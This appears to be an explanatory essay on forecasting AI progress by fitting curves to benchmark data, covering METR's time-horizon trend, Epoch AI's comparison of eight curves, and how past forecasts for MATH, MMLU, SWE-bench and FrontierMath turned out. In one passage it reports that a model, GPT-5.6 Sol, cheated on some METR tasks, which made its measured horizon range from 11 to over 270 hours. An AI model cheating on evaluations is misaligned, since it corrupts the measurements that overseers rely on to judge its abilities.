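| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible curves | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponential | 2,875 |

The errors of 27 and 340 correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. The single logistic has the much smaller error, but the two curves were fitted to minimise different kinds of error. Ge and colleagues chose the logistic's constants to minimise squared errors in minutes, the same measure they used to compare the curves. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

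Measuring errors in minutes rather than logarithms gives long horizons far more weight. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squares, while the same miss on the first GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds 0.3. In logarithms, the two misses count equally.

The last row of the table shows that the comparison is flawed. The exponential version of the two-part model turns into METR's curve when *B* is close to zero, so it should fit at least about as well. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to yet another target, the models' successes and failures on individual tasks.

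Extra constants also help a curve fit the data more closely. METR's line has two, the single logistic has three and the two-part model has six, all fitted to 15 record models. Every error in the table is measured on the same models used to fit the constants. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all these problems and call for tests on later data.

### What the 2026 models showed

Their model allows such a test because its forecast stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it. At first, though, measurement error hid the difference. METR (2026) says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in either direction, and wider for recent models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

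GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026, also cheated on some tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours when counting the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when excluding them, and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new test that includes much longer tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

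A work week is about 40 hours. METR's original line, which doubles every 196 days, reaches only about 8 hours by September 2026 when started from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the two-part model would be lower. With the doubling times measured since 2024, the exponential reaches about 20 hours (doubling every 109 days) or 30 hours (every 89 days).

The predicted plateau had not appeared by autumn 2026. METR's long-run line was also far too low, so the result supports a faster exponential than the one with the R² of 0.98. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but the gap between 8 hours and 40 hours is larger than METR's usual error bars.

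Another breakthrough could explain the continued growth under the two-part model, but there would need to be some way to identify it other than the growth itself. The plateau may also have come later than forecast, because the date of the second inflection point was estimated from about a year of reasoning models.

The continued growth also covers only part of "AI ability". METR's update included work that calls for judgement, such as designing new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

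### Rival curves and an uneven scale

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used item response theory to estimate the models' abilities and tested four types of trend on METR's revised task data: a straight line in ability (which means exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off.

All four predicted left-out results about equally well. Their average forecasts for two very long time horizons were much further apart.

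| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The data did not change the assumed range for that date, so they contained no information about it. METR replied that the steeper curves would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. The analyst then added the older models, and the four fits remained close.

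Some weaknesses in METR's data have little effect on the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all horizons are too long by the same factor, their logarithms are too high by the same amount, so the trend line shifts up but keeps the same slope.

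Errors in measured task times would change the slope of the trend if they grew with task length. For example, if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look too short and recent progress too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The scale may be uneven too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly increased among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, but rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

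This could account for part of the speed-up around the first reasoning models. Lee puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024, so the record crossed the easy stretch between those dates. But it can't explain the growth since then from 40 minutes to 40 hours, which is almost six doublings in less than two years.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures. Two were the logarithm of METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's own index, the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. Epoch AI built the other two from results on mathematics tests and on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test. It fitted eight curves to each measure *y*, with time *t* in years.

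| Curve | Formula | Growth it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Two lines | Separate *a* and *b* for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new constant rate |
| Bent line | A line with at most one bend | One change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Speeds up |
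| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

Because the horizon is expressed as a logarithm, the single line represents METR's ordinary exponential growth, and the exponential curve represents much faster growth. None of the curves levels off at a ceiling, so the study tests whether progress sped up, not whether Ge and colleagues' S-curve fits better than an exponential.

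Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways. One version used only models that set a new record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record into daily values, one by holding the best result flat until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The straight lines keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same for all four versions.

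Epoch AI judged the curves using an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured how well the curve predicted later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It checked forecasts for the next model and for the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month forecast as the main test beforehand.

If we fit the curves to only the first four of the five hypothetical scores, the straight line predicts 56.5% for the fifth model, the exponential 65.3% and the logistic 58.6%. The fifth score is 62%. The straight line misses it by 5.5 points, compared with 2.2 in an ordinary fit. The exponential is 3.3 points too high and the logistic 3.4 points too low, so even this fairer test doesn't show which of those two is better.

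Epoch AI also checked whether its rankings depended on a few observations. It reran the comparison, leaving out one model at a time or, for the daily data, one continuous tenth of the record at a time. It counted a curve among the best-performing if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check rather than a formal statistical test.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the two-line curve did best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single line did best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on that test and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could easily go undetected.

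Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate even where the evidence for a speed-up was strong, because several accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the two lines. Suppose one curve rises by 14 index points a year, and another starts at the same rate but speeds up, following 14*t* + 2*t*², where *t* is in years. After six months they have risen by 7.0 and 7.5 points. The 90% range for a single model's index is about five points wide, so a half-point difference is too small to detect. After three years the gains are 42 and 60 points, a difference of 18 points.

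The two-line curve also benefited from some hindsight. Epoch AI sorted models into reasoning and non-reasoning types in 2026, when people already knew that the distinction mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit the second line to. The cause of the break is also uncertain, because three things changed within a few months of one another: models began to write out long chains of reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), and models got more computing power when answering.

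All three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks.

### A second possible break

The trend may break again, as it did with reasoning models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

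The case for a speed-up depends partly on a few models that outsiders can't test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Adding newer unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In that case, a return to the normal pace would look like a speed-up.

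### A checklist for fitted curves

1. State the curve, the choice of models and the main test before looking at the results. If a forecast makes an exception for breakthroughs, say what would count as one. A forecast with a date on which it can fail, like the July 2026 date in Ge and colleagues' model, is worth more than a slightly closer fit.

2. Test the curve on models released after the fit, or at least hide the latest models while fitting it. Any grouping of models must also use only what people knew at the time. The test period has to be long enough for the rival curves to differ by more than the measurement error.

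3. Drop each model in turn and fit the curve again. Where possible, do the same with the tasks behind each score. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original test had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models of 2025, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

4. Publish the rival fits and their forecasts next to the preferred one. Fit every curve to the same target, score it with the same error measure, and include at least one that can level off. If the fits are equally good but the forecasts differ by years, publish the whole range of dates.

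## How forecasts from benchmark curves have fared

Since 2021, forecasters have published predictions of AI benchmark scores for specific dates. Enough of those dates have passed to show how large the errors are and what causes them.

### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks. Two tested computer vision, and the other two, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of competition problems that need written answers, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

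*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results. The best MMLU score was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%, and the MATH forecast missed by much more. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The two vision forecasts were within four points of the results, and one was too high.

The table shows the 2021 forecasts for MATH, along with the results for the first two years. The best score when the forecasters started was 6.9%.

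| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | – |
| June 2025 | 52% | – |

The forecasts follow a roughly logistic curve, with log-odds rising by about 0.7 a year. The actual log-odds rose by 2.6 in the first year, much faster than forecast, and by 0.8 in the second, close to the forecast pace. If the forecasters had started from the actual 2022 score and kept their own second-year rise, they would have predicted 65% for 2023, less than five points too low.

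That jump came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, whose results appeared on the forecasts' target date. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Carelessness due to low pay may not fully explain the forecasting errors, even though each benchmark's prize pool was only $5,000. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

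In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. For MATH he listed possible improvements, such as better prompts and more training data, and estimated what each might add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the actual gain was 18 points, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, was at the 66th percentile. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data, but most of the improvements on his list happened. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, another prediction site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

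Experienced forecasters had similar trouble in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions, gave a probability of 9.3% to the eventual MATH outcome and 7.2% to the eventual MMLU outcome. Experts in the field gave them 21.4% and 25%.

Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This is weak support for extrapolating AI benchmarks, because the comparison covers 38 questions, some about energy or nuclear weapons, and many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

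### From release date to Elo to score

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best models' scores. For their main forecasts, they used a two-step method that first predicts a general measure of ability, then uses that measure to predict scores.

The measure is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and choose the better one. Wins raise a model's rating and losses lower it. The rating has no upper limit, but it is meaningful only relative to the other models on the site.

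1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of the record models: Elo = *a* + *b* × date.

2. Fit an S-shaped curve from Elo to the benchmark score, using weaker models as well: score = 1/(1 + e^(−(*g* + *h* × Elo))).

To forecast a score, the analyst puts a future date into the first formula and the resulting Elo into the second. Suppose the best Elo rises by 100 points a year and every 50 points double the odds of success on a benchmark. The odds then quadruple each year, so a score of 50% rises to 80% after one year and 94% after two.

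Substituting the first formula into the second gives a logistic curve in the release date, with a 100% ceiling and a growth rate of *b* × *h*. The two-step method therefore produces the same type of curve as a direct logistic fit, but from different data. A new benchmark may have only a few record scores, but the first step can use ratings of models that were never tested on it, and the second can use models that never set a record.

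Pimpale and colleagues back-tested the six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, including GPQA. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and used an expanding window, which Epoch AI later also used for its eight curves. The table gives the typical miss (the root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
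|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It did best, but Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for their forecasts because almost every leading model had a public Elo rating. The 1.3-point difference between the two is too small to matter with so few record models. Some test periods also lasted only two months, while the forecasts looked almost a year ahead.

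### The forecasts for January 2026

The forecasts covered three tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task. SWE-bench Verified tests programming, Cybench tests cybersecurity, and RE-Bench tests machine-learning research. RE-Bench is scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1.

An agent's score depends heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple setup and 62% with the best public one. They therefore made separate forecasts for simple and best setups on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. They expected agents with a simple setup to score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. The next table shows their forecasts for the best setups, except on RE-Bench, where they had results only from agents with little tuning.

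Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results alongside the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

| Benchmark | Two-step forecast, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The method's forecast was six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Its RE-Bench forecast was also far too low, though better agent software could explain part of that gap. The RE-Bench result comes from only five of the seven tasks.

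Some of the error must come from the link between Elo and the individual tests, because all three forecasts use the same line from date to Elo. If the only error were that models improved faster than that line, all three forecasts would have been too low, but the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high.

One possible cause is the curve's 100% ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's problems are faulty. The models it had tested had together solved 87% of the benchmark's problems, so a single model would have had to match their combined total to meet the forecast. Scaling the curve down to a 93% ceiling lowers the forecast from 87% to 81%, almost exactly the result. But refitting the curve with the lower ceiling would also make it steeper, which would cancel part of the correction. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems held the scores at 80%, and suggests that models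 may still have lacked some abilities or that chance played a part.

The survey's respondents made the same mistake on SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that scores had reached the steep part of an S-curve and would soon approach saturation. On Cybench, some didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and many thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

The survey did well overall. On FrontierMath, the set of very hard maths problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. However, its respondents were not typical. Most came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

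### Limits set by training compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, from February 2026, replaces the release date with training compute. It estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute don't exceed:

limit = *y*₀ + *L*/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *βz*))),

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, *y*₀ is the floor and *y*₀ + *L* is the ceiling. Using the 98th percentile instead of the record reduces the influence of freak results. One small model scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, for example, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. The estimated limit for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is 42% on GPQA and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

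The study tested whether the limits last by sorting open models into four release periods ending in March 2025. It fitted the curve to one period and measured the share of models in the next that stayed below it. On GPQA and three other benchmarks, that share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, too many newer models exceeded the limit, especially in the earliest comparison.

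The study then tested about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old limits mostly held, with MATH again the main exception. In a separate fit by model size, the estimated limit for a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) rose over the period covered, from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

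For GPQA Diamond, the study used Epoch AI's results for leading closed models whose training compute is known. An S-curve and a more flexible rising curve gave nearly the same limits. Their agreement supports the S-shape but doesn't test a forecast, because both curves describe the same models used to fit them.

The stable GPQA limit for open models also does little to help predict the record. The period-by-period tests covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, and record models often use more. The curve gives a score for a given amount of training compute, but not the date when anyone will train a model with that much. In the last three months of 2024, o1 raised the GPQA Diamond record from 62% to 77% while the limit for open models held steady.

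### Todd's review

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

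Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress. In March 2025 he estimated what AI could do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, including a score of 32% on FrontierMath. The record score passed 32% a year early and reached 94% by September 2026.

His forecast of 32% was cautious, because OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% by the beginning of 2025. It implied a gain of only eight points in two years, or 0.2 a year in log-odds, while the log-odds of the GPQA record had been rising by about 1.3 a year.

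Corrections to the test could partly explain why Todd's forecast was too low. An early version of FrontierMath had faults in 43% of its main questions. If the 94% score comes from a corrected version, and no model could have earned credit for the faulty questions, it would equal about 54% on the early version, which is still far above the forecast.

Earlier forecasts showed a similar pattern. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an analysis of Metaculus questions in 2023. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as the growth of computing power.

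In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks have been too high for real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but Naam's objection concerns performance on real work, which benchmark scores don't measure.

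Revenue, another such outcome, grew faster than expected. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers may find AI worth paying for even if it can't yet complete long, messy projects alone.

### Which errors a better curve can prevent

Choosing the wrong type of curve is the easiest error to prevent. The exponential fitted to GPQA scores passed 100% in October 2025, which any curve capped at 100% would have avoided. The maximum score was known when the test came out, so choosing a capped curve didn't require new data.

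A forecast can also have a reasonable shape but the wrong speed. Cybench's best score rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, an increase of 2.1 in log-odds, while the two-step forecast of 66% implied an increase of 1.3. Another S-curve fitted to the same early scores would probably have been too slow as well. More data can improve the estimated speed, but without it a forecaster can only give a wider range. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. That range of almost eight years is of little use for planning. Agents matched the experts by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date and only a few months after the start of the range.

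No curve fitted to old scores could have predicted when Minerva or the first reasoning models would arrive. Pimpale and colleagues knew about o1 and warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out gains from longer reasoning. Steinhardt's approach of listing possible improvements can help because it makes a forecaster consider methods that haven't yet affected benchmark scores.

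When a forecast is too low, it takes several later scores to tell whether a new method caused a one-time jump or the forecast assumed too slow a pace. On MATH, the 2023 result showed that the pace had returned to normal after one jump. Cybench has only one result to compare with the forecast, so reasoning models may have caused a jump there too, or progress may have been faster than forecast all along.

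Forecasters can prevent some of the errors that come from the test itself. Fitting the curve with several plausible ceilings makes a forecast less dependent on a wrong one, such as the 92% that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* estimated for GPQA. No curve can predict a later revision of the questions, as happened with FrontierMath, but a forecaster can specify which version of the test the forecast applies to.
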